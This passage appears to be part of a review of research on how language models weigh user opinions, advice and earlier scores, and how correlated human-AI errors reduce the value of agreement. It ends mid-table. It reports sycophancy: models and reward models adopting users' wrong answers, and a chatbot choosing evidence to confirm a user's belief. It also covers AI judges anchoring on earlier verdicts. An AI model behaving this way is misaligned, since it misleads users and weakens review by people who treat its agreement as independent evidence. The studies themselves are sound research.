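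Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the same fault in five reward models. They used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The oldest model did worst, but a much newer one reached 58%.

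Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They compared a reward model's internal activity for answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, averaged the difference, and subtracted that component from the model's calculations. Agreement with wrong suggestions fell in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question set, but one of the three exceptions was serious.

| Reward model and question set | Follows wrong suggestions, before → after | Follows right suggestions when wrong alone, before → after |
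|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the last row, the change made the reward model follow wrong suggestions more often and right ones much less often. Even where the change worked as intended, it usually removed a good deal of helpful agreement, which fell in 18 of the 20 combinations. Fein and colleagues conclude that this bias is too entangled with useful signals for such a simple correction. They did not measure how much of the bias passes into chat models during training.

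### When the user's opinion is evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of information, usually to good effect, and that sycophancy occurs when they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight. They object to treating sycophancy mainly as a bid for approval. In their tests, models adopted a false answer more often when a textbook or an expert endorsed it than when the user did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt listed a higher accuracy rate for it.

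The models shifted about as much when the researchers told them that only an independent grader would see the answer. This is good evidence that they were not adjusting their answers to whoever was reading. Human raters may still have contributed to the shift, because a habit of agreement learned in training could persist whoever reads the answer. The user also had more influence than a neutral third party making the same unsupported claim.

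Better evidence that sycophancy and accepting correct information share a process comes from an experiment on two small open models. In each model, researchers set to zero the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept nearly all of their general abilities, but they also became less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources.

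The same trade-off appears in the two Claude models. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and a credible source's answer in 27%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A test that counted only shifts toward users would rank Opus 5 far ahead, even though it gave a credible source only slightly more weight than a user's unsupported claim. In the terms used earlier for human judges, the two models differ greatly in response bias, and a low sycophancy rate alone is weak evidence of discrimination ability.

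Users' opinions can also help a model more than they hurt it. At the average rates Seo and colleagues report, a model that answers 57 of 100 questions correctly on its own would get about 77 right if users gave correct opinions and 50 if they gave incorrect ones. It would benefit overall if users were right more than about a quarter of the time. The true threshold is probably higher, because users are more likely to be right on easy questions that the model can already answer.

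Still, the objection doesn't justify every shift toward a user's opinion. Models shifted far more when users wrote "we think" instead of "I think", though the plural adds little evidence. Users' claims of expertise made almost no difference, even though an expert's opinion should usually count for more than a novice's. Models do have some reason to doubt credentials they can't check. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' shifts with Bayes' rule, found that the harm from sycophancy depends on how a model handles evidence in general. Sycophancy significantly increased error in most models that already revised their beliefs too much. In a model that revises too little, shifting toward the user's opinion could partly correct the problem.

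A well-calibrated advisor would weigh the user's opinion by how often such users are right. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70%, B 20%, and C and D 5% each. The user says B. If users who are wrong choose evenly among the wrong options, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| How often such users are right | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 70% | 20% |
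| 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 80% | 22% | 75% |

In the middle row, the advisor should keep its answer but express much less confidence in it. Tests that record only the final answer would miss this drop in confidence. They would also count the switch in the bottom row as sycophancy whenever the user turned out to be wrong, even though switching was the right response given what the advisor knew. Collins found the same mistake in research on people who follow AI advice.

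The best estimate may not be the best advice, however, because a user who receives an estimate that already includes their opinion may count that opinion twice. In the earlier example, the person's estimate is 100, the AI's is 120, and the ideal weights are 0.2 and 0.8. An AI that blends in the person's estimate will report 116. If the person mistakes this for an independent view and gives it a weight of 0.8, they will settle on 112.8 instead of 116, which gives their own opinion a total weight of 0.36 instead of 0.2. A careful advisor would therefore give the answer it reached without the user's opinion, then state separately how far that opinion should change it.

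## How an AI decision maker weighs advice, numbers and earlier scores

An AI can also make the final decision, with a person or another AI as its advisor. Companies already use language models to mark exam answers, review code and moderate comments. In this role, a model can give advice too much or too little weight even when no user has stated an opinion for it to agree with.

### When a model can see its first answer

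People remember their initial answer, so an ordinary judge-advisor experiment can't show how they would have treated the advice without that memory. With a language model, researchers can delete the answer from the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, a study led from Google DeepMind. Their main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, and 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities.

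After the model answered, a second message gave it an answer attributed to another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers made up this advisor, so they could choose its answers and accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The model could also see its first answer in half of the conditions, and saw "xx" in its place in the other half.

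Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. Nearly all the changes came after opposing advice, which reversed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, because its answers vary from run to run. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information.

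In a test with a much easier question, which of two numbers is even, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was still processing the question rather than just copying its earlier answer.

The effect depended on whose answer it appeared to be. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% against 31.3%). Sanz-Guerrero (2026) reports in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that presenting a model's own answer as if the user had written it made the model less overconfident and improved the match between its confidence and its accuracy by up to 26%. Ordinary anchoring would pull a model toward a visible answer whoever had given it, so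 the effect in Gemma seems to be narrower than anchoring.

A larger Gemma model and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Kumaran and colleagues published a later version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to newer models. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested how confidence changes when Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 build on their own earlier answers. The pattern differed from model to model.

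### How far opposing advice should move a model

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for these revisions. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.75 in its answer to a two-option question, and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees. If the model is right, the advisor must be wrong, which happens 30% of the time. If the model is wrong, the advisor must be right, which happens 70% of the time. The model's new confidence should therefore be

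(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.40 ≈ 0.56

The correct drop of about 0.19 still leaves the model above one half, so it should keep its answer. A drop twice as large would leave it at about 0.38, and it would switch to the advisor's answer.

Kumaran and colleagues found overreactions of about this size. Opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount when the first answer was hidden, and by 2.0 times when it was visible, after the researchers subtracted the boost that comes from seeing the answer. Agreeing advice raised confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount. The next table applies these averages to the example and adds back the 0.21 boost where the first answer is visible.

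| Advice | First answer | Correct confidence | Confidence at Gemma's average rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 0.56 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the model's confidence ends up close to right because it gives too much weight to both the objection and its own earlier answer, and the two errors nearly cancel. The experiment shows the same pattern overall. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was on average 0.30 too low when its earlier answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Correcting only one of the errors could therefore make the model's decisions worse.

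The overreaction is clearest when the advice is worthless. With two options, an advisor who is right 50% of the time does no better than chance, so a model should ignore the advice. More generally, a model should switch to the advisor's answer only when the advisor's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. Yet with its first answer hidden, Gemma had an even chance of switching to the answer of an advisor with 50% accuracy when its confidence was 0.77. For advisors with 60% and 70% accuracy, it had an even chance of switching at confidences of 0.92 and 0.96.

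The invitation to reconsider could hint that the first answer was wrong, but it probably doesn't explain the overreaction, because the same invitation accompanied the blank advice, and Gemma's confidence in its hidden answers stayed almost exactly right on average there. The prompt also said that the advisor had been trained on the same data, so it might have made the same mistakes, whereas the benchmark assumes independent errors. Allowing for shared mistakes makes the overreaction in the example look slightly worse. If a model is right on 75% of questions, its advisor on 70%, and both on 60%, then the model alone is right on 15% and the advisor alone on 10%. The model would be right in 60% of their disagreements, rather than the 56% expected if errors were independent.

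Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences, which teaches models to defer to users, may also have taught them to defer to others generally. That could explain the reaction to opposing advice, but it doesn't explain why a model resists advice so much more when its own answer is visible.

### Whose advice counts

The advisors in that experiment differed only in their stated accuracy. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied who gave the advice and did not state the advisors' accuracy. They gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and morality. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the user had asked nine domain experts the same question and all nine had answered no. Other versions replaced the experts with friends or other language models, or used groups of one, three or five. The unanimous answer was correct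 half the time, whatever the source.

| Questions | Wrong without advice | Followed nine other models when they were wrong | Followed nine experts when they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Morality | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

The first column matters because a model that would have answered wrongly anyway also counts as following wrong advice. Compared with that column, nine other models had little effect on the reading questions, while nine experts roughly tripled the error rate. Friends had about as much influence as other models, so the "expert" label made the difference, not the fact that the advisors were human.

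When one expert and one language model gave conflicting advice, the four models mostly kept the answer they had given without advice, changing it in 7% of cases on the reading and reasoning questions and 13% on the moral ones. When they did change their answer, they sided with the expert 81% to 95% of the time, but with a friend only 28% to 40% of the time when a friend replaced the expert.

This preference for experts may be reasonable, because the models couldn't have known that a coin flip had determined the experts' answers, and nine experts who agree are usually strong evidence. For one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much incorrect advice shifted the odds of a yes or no answer on the reading questions. Nine experts multiplied the odds in favour of their answer by about 2,900, nine other models by 40 and nine friends by 10. These factors would be right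 under Bayes' rule if the nine advisors were independent and each correct 71%, 60% and 56% of the time, respectively.

Those implied accuracies are rough, because a model's raw odds are often too extreme. The researchers who tested Gemma had to shrink its odds considerably to match its accuracy. Still, 71% is hardly too high for an expert, and 60% looks low for other language models, since the four models in the study answered almost 90% of the reading questions correctly. However, nine similar models would probably share many of their errors, so their agreement deserves less weight than agreement among nine independent advisors.

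### Earlier scores and verdicts

Organisations that use AI to evaluate work often send low-scoring texts back for revision, then have a model score them again. The earlier score may still be in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that score affects the new one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The prompt contained no history, a remark that the text was a revision, or that remark with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from 0 to 3.99, so all were rejections. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 evaluations.

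Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the full history. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Because many of the texts were close to the threshold, these drops lowered the acceptance rate by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

Whether the number itself caused the drop is less clear. If the models were anchoring on the earlier score, a score of 1 should pull the new one down further than a score of 3.9. GPT-4.1's average for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the value of the earlier score made almost no difference. The remark about a revision lowered the average to 4.80 on its own. For one summary, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score. The first result suggests that the model treated any rejection as a sign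 of a flawed text, while the second looks more like anchoring. The experiment included no high earlier scores, so it can't show whether one would raise the new score.

An earlier rejection is normally some evidence of a flaw, and the models were not told that the scores were random, so giving the rejection some weight is defensible if the goal is the best estimate of quality. But if the second evaluation is meant to check the first, it should give the first no weight.

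Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a real compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when the prompt included no earlier label, and 25 when it included the wrong one. The researchers also inserted wrong labels for 219 other messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of these correctly without an earlier label, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 when the prompt included it. A second model that is given the first one's output may therefore correct fewer existing errors and also adopt new ones.

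A model's earlier verdicts on other items can also influence its next one. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had 12 models make yes-or-no judgments about computer code, online comments and meals. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed. After earlier judgments, the verdict differed from the model's usual one in 15.3% of cases. Chance probably accounts for only a small part of this, because repeated runs in fresh conversations gave the same verdict about 97% of the time.

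Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty, and it didn't matter where in the conversation they appeared. They changed 29% of later verdicts on code, 11% on comments and 6% on meals. The people who sorted the items into clear and ambiguous cases for Temkit also agreed least about the code. Temkit's definitions and summary are inconsistent about which way the verdicts moved, so the number of changed verdicts is more reliable than the direction of the change.

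### Numbers in the prompt

A number in the request itself can also affect a model's answer. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven errors. One version of the prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and another understated it by two. This difference of four changed the number of errors reported by 3.3 to 3.7 for the GPT and Claude models, but by only about 0.2 for two Gemini models.

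In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when it wasn't told how many there were. When told there were six, it listed the same error and five false ones. On average, giving the models the true number made their counts much more accurate but improved their corrections only slightly.

Yang points out that this may be obedience rather than anchoring. A human proofreader told that a text contains exactly six errors would also keep looking for the sixth. The Gemini models are not necessarily better at resisting false information, because they reported two or three errors too few in every version, including the one with no number.

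A clearly irrelevant number gives a better test of anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment for six small, old models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Each prompt mentioned a wheel or something similar that had stopped at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of United Nations members were, for instance, Asian countries. The study calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. The higher number usually moved these probabilities toward higher answers, typically by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 among people in the original experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human one comes from a single question.

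In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) added a more careful control. Their prompts began with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine displaying a number, and the control version replaced the number with a row of X's. Four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then chose among nine possible answers to a factual question. In all four, low numbers lowered the average answer and high numbers raised it. The effect was largest in the Qwen model trained to follow instructions, whose average answer moved by 14% of the range of options after a low number and 20% after a high one. Because the number was neither evidence nor an instruction, the whole shift was anchoring.

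Models are easier to influence when they are unsure. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that more confident models were less prone to anchoring on an irrelevant number, whether or not they were right. Similarly, the history of earlier verdicts had about twice as much effect on items where a model's answers already varied, and Gemma gave up its less confident answers more readily. Resistance to influence is therefore a sign of accuracy only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

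Asking the model how sure it is may not reveal this. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers track whether they are correct, while the confidence it states in words mainly tracks how ready it is to commit to an answer.

### Models and people compared

Like human judges, models favour their own first answer, revise it more when they are unsure, give extra weight to experts and shift toward arbitrary numbers. Both can also respond to the wrong signs of a good advisor. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants relied too much on overconfident advisors, even though they partly corrected for the overconfidence. Participants also made too little use of changes in an advisor's confidence from one question to the next, which were a good guide to accuracy.

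Gemma resembles people less closely in the details. People usually give an advisor's estimate less weight than it deserves, whereas Gemma gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved. Attachment to a first answer also seems to work differently. In the calorie experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, a private opinion was enough to make people use others' estimates less. Gemma's attachment depended on a visible record of its answer. When researchers hid that answer, the model followed opposing advice 85% of the time, even though it still had all the knowledge that had produced the answer.

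People also tend to defend a choice only if they believe it was theirs, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that humans and models may share a basic strategy of staying consistent with past choices. That is possible, but the usual explanations for the human tendency, such as saving mental effort and avoiding regret, don't easily apply to a language model. A model could learn the same behaviour from text, because people who have just given an answer in writing usually go on to defend it.

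Anchoring also has several possible causes. One explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and stop adjusting too soon. A model may shift its answer toward a number mentioned just before a question because such numbers are relevant to the answer in most of the text it learned from. It may also have read about the wheel-of-fortune experiment, which is why Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of the main results. The study also cautions that a model can reproduce the human pattern without the thought process behind it.

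Two language models can behave alike while differing internally. Owusu and colleagues traced which internal connections carried the effect of the slot-machine number, and found them mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models and mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. This doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because different layers could perform the same computation. But if similar behaviour doesn't establish that two networks of nearly the same design share a mechanism, it is weak evidence that a network and a person share one.

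## What agreement between a person and an AI is worth

When a person and an AI give the same answer, their agreement can be strong evidence that the answer is right, or no evidence at all. Suppose each works alone on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80.

If their errors are independent, the AI does equally well on the questions the person gets right and those the person gets wrong. Both are right on 0.7 × 80 = 56 questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 20 = 6. They also agree on those 6, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So they agree on 62 questions and are right on 56 of them, or 90%.

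Now suppose they are both wrong on the same 12 questions instead of 6, but each is as accurate as before. The person is then wrong alone on 30 − 12 = 18 questions and the AI on 20 − 12 = 8, which leaves 62 that both get right. They agree on 74 questions and are right on 62 of them, or 84%.

The AI might also receive the person's answer and switch to it. With independent errors, the two disagree on 38 questions. The person is right on 14 of these and the AI on 24. If the AI switches on half of each group, the two agree on 7 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones. They then agree on 81 questions and are right on 63 of them, or 78%. If the AI always switches, they agree on all 100 questions and are right on the 70 that the person got right.

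| Per 100 questions | Both right | Only person right | Only AI right | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 90% |
| More shared errors | 62 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 84% |
| AI gives way in half of disagreements | 63 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 78% |
| AI always agrees | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% |

Agreement is useful here mainly for deciding which answers to review. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, an organisation could accept the answers they agree on, which are right 90% of the time, and review the disagreements, where the AI is right only 63% of the time. An AI that gives way to the person hides many of the cases that most need review. On the 81 agreed questions in the third row, its unprompted answers would have been right 68 times (84%). If the person gave way in half of the disagreements instead, the agreed answers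 would also be right 84% of the time.

An AI that defers to users more often when they are right can improve its answers and still make its agreement less informative. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, models switched to the user's answer in about 53% of cases where only the user was right, and gave up a right answer in about 20% of cases where the user was wrong. At those rates, the AI in the example would get about 83 questions right instead of 80, but when it agreed with the person, their shared answer would be right only about 85% of the time instead of 90%.

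For yes-or-no questions, the reliability of agreed answers depends on just three quantities:

share of agreed answers that are right = (agreement rate + person's accuracy + AI's accuracy − 1) / (2 × agreement rate)

If the two share more errors and so agree in 74% of cases, for example, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 1.48 = 0.84. For given accuracies, the more often the two agree, the less each agreement is worth. If the AI has seen the person's opinion, the formula must use the accuracy of the answers the AI gives after seeing it.

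### Influence and common causes

Influence during a conversation and common causes of error both reduce the value of agreement, but only influence has a simple remedy, which is to ask the AI the same question in a new conversation without mentioning the person's opinion. In the example, this would raise the value of agreement from 78% back to 90%. If the person and the AI also shared 12 errors before they talked, agreement would be worth 76% when the AI gave way half the time, and a new conversation would raise that only to 84%.

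Misleading evidence can produce those 12 shared errors even if the person and the AI never interact. Suppose the evidence is misleading on 20 of the 100 questions. The person gets 80% of the ordinary questions right and 30% of the misleading ones, while the AI gets 95% and 20%. Their overall scores are still 70 and 80, and their errors are independent within each kind of question. But both are wrong on about 1 ordinary question and 11 misleading ones. When they agree, they are right 99% of the time on ordinary questions and only 10% on misleading ones. The overall figure of 84% is therefore a poor guide to a particular case, and a better estimate requires knowing which kind of question it is.

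Software engineers found the same problem in a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program, which Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. Over a million tests, the versions failed together substantially more often than independent errors would predict. Some inputs are harder for every program. Amoei and colleagues expect the same of doctors and language models, and cite evidence that breast lesions hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. They add that a model trained on medical text may learn the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors.

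The trial by Everett and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much agreement comes from influence. The researchers compared the model's recommended next steps with those that doctors had written before seeing its output. The model's recommendations included all of the doctor's in 24% of sampled cases when it had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 52% when it had. So perhaps half of the complete agreement in the second group would have occurred even if the model had not seen the doctor's answers, either because both were right or because they made the same mistake. With only 29 cases in each group, that share is very uncertain.

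### How closely human and AI errors match

The most direct measurement comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 items, many of them related to AI safety, such as whether a chatbot was lying or whether a plan was dangerous. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

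The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. If the person and the AI in the yes-or-no example had this correlation, they would both be wrong on about 13 or 14 questions, and the answers they agreed on would be right 82% of the time.

The figure for one person might be lower, because taking the most common of three answers removes some individual mistakes and leaves the ones people share. The researchers also chose tasks on which AI models did fairly badly. Most of the instructions they checked did not say whether people could look things up, so some may have asked a chatbot, in which case its influence on their answers would explain part of the correlation.

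Shi and colleagues also gave people AI help in the form of three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The panels' overall accuracy with this help was 61.7%, barely different from their accuracy without it. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong in a separate test, accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. The share of items that both the panels and Sonnet got wrong was therefore higher with help, at about 28% compared with 22%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

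Human and AI errors are not always so closely related. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of fine-tuned language models with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The models and the experts were both wrong on 22.5% of the pitches, close to the 21.7% expected if their errors were independent. 89 pitches are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but one as high as 0.41 looks unlikely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports that people and an AI differed in which tasks they got wrong, especially in detecting deception.

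Two AI models tend to have more errors in common than a person and a model do. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's errors was 0.60. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with language models on 2,133 medical cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. According to Amoei and colleagues, this study also found that errors differed more between humans and models than among models.

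*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between models' errors on a much larger scale. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

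More answer options usually make agreement more informative, because two parties can be wrong in different ways. With four options and independent errors, the person and the AI in the example would still both be wrong on 6 questions. If they chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree on only 2 of those, and the answers they agreed on would be right 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. At that rate, the answers the person and the AI agreed on would be right 94% of the time.

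Some shared errors may be faults in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. This could become more common as models improve and make fewer real errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI grader. Possible causes included shared training, overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between them.

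Shared errors are also hard to measure when both parties are very accurate. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which a hospital checks 1,000 cases. The clinician is wrong on 9.5% of them, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%, about twice the 0.7% expected if their errors were independent. If both give the same wrong answer in those cases, they are right 98% of the time when they agree, instead of 99%, and the number of errors hidden by agreement doubles. The 1.5% is only 15 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.5%.

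Any procedure that reviews only disagreements will miss cases where the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. In a hybrid confirmation tree, for example, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person settles disagreements. Simulations in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) show that a high correlation between human and machine can remove the tree's advantage.

### Estimates with correlated errors

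For numerical estimates, correlation changes how much weight the judge should give the advice. If J is the spread of the judge's errors, A the spread of the advisor's and r the correlation between them, an answer that gives the advice a weight w has an error variance of

(1 − w)²J² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)rJA

and this is smallest when

w = (J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

When r = 0, this is the earlier formula for independent errors, where the best weight on the AI was 0.8 with an error spread of 10 for the person and 5 for the AI. With the same spreads and r = 0.5, the best weight is (100 − 25) / (125 − 50) = 1. The person's estimate then adds nothing, because on average the person's error equals the AI's error plus unrelated noise.

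| Correlation | Best weight on the AI | Error spread at best weight | Error spread at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The less accurate party's estimate becomes useless when r, the correlation between the two parties' errors, equals the smaller error spread divided by the larger, here 5/10. At higher correlations, the best weight on the AI's estimate is above 1. If the person says 100, the AI says 120 and the correlation is 0.7, the best estimate is about 124. The person's errors then tend to be larger versions of the AI's, so when the person's estimate is far below the AI's, both are probably too low. Few judges know the correlation well enough to use this. Someone who wrongly assumes independent errors and gives the AI a weight of 0.8 does worse than someone who copies the AI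 once the correlation exceeds about 0.3.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between human and AI errors by comparing people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. When the forecasts were of effects found in 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and adding the AI's forecasts to the best prediction based on the human forecasts reduced the average squared error by about 3%. For a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96, and adding the AI's forecasts brought no visible improvement.

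The 0.96 probably exaggerates how much people and the models think alike. If two forecasters both give an event a 60% chance, both are 40 points too low if it happens and 60 points too high if it doesn't. Their errors match because they face the same unpredictable outcome, even if neither reasoned badly.

Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's. Asking it to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation between the model's errors and people's from 0.22 to −0.34 for the social science experiments. The model's squared error grew by almost a quarter, but the combined forecast improved, with about 6% less error than the human forecasts alone. So a less accurate advisor can be more useful if its errors differ from people's. Byun and Wilder obtained a negative correlation only with this prompt and dataset.

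Their theory shows why people who are unsure how accurate an AI is should care about the sign of the correlation between their errors and the AI's. If the correlation is negative and the AI is at least somewhat informative, some way of using its forecasts is sure to help. If the correlation is positive, a person can be sure of a benefit only if the AI is accurate enough, and their own error large enough, to outweigh the overlap in errors.

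### Many teams and one model

Agreement among several teams can also mislead when they all consult the same AI. Suppose five teams, each right 70% of the time, separately answer the same yes-or-no question. They all agree about 17% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 99% of the time. If each team instead adopts the answer of the same 80% accurate AI in a random half of cases, each team's accuracy rises to 75%. But they now all agree 38% of the time, and unanimous answers are right only 94% of the time. The share of cases where all five are wrong rises from 0.24% to 2.3%.

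An outsider may count five results as separate confirmations when much of their agreement comes from one source. This could easily happen in research, since the coding agent in the farming trial made the same choices in nearly every run when it worked alone.

Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used one model and got the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If each firm ranked applicants independently at random, almost everyone would get at least one. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got none. Some of them may have been poorly qualified, and good recruiters working separately would have rejected them too. But an applicant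 with 20 rejections could easily overestimate how many independent opinions those rejections represent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI models that evaluate other systems' work. At that correlation, the average score from ten equally accurate evaluators is about as precise as the average from three or four independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the evaluators as independent.

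### When an AI echoes a belief

An AI that always agrees does the most harm when the person thinks its answer is independent. In the yes-or-no example, that person would be 90% confident in every answer but right only 70% of the time.

The same can happen gradually over a conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the AI says nothing false and the user isn't thinking wishfully. In the paper's model, a user forms a belief from some initial evidence, tells a chatbot what it is, and receives new examples. A neutral chatbot draws the examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws them as though the user's belief were true. Unaware of this, the user updates by Bayes' rule as if the examples were a fair sample.

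Suppose many managers are investigating a fall in sales, and the evidence gives a 60% chance that the cause is price and a 40% chance that it is quality. If price is the cause, 80% of customer complaints will be about price and the rest about quality. If quality is the cause, the proportions are reversed. Sixty percent of the managers tell a chatbot that they suspect price, and 40% that they suspect quality. The chatbot shows each manager a complaint drawn at random from the mix their theory predicts, so 56% of them see a complaint about price. If they treat it as a random sample of the real complaints, Bayes' rule makes them 86% confident that price is the cause, and the other 44% become 27% confident. Their average confidence is still 60%, whatever the real cause, so the managers disagree more but are no closer to the truth as a group.

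A manager who keeps blaming price will become almost certain that price is the cause. After five complaints, four about price and one about quality, Bayes' rule gives a 99% chance that it is. The manager's only mistake is believing that the sample was fair, since the conclusion would be right if it were.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people who tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but 2-4-6 can easily suggest a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received new numbers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

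| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
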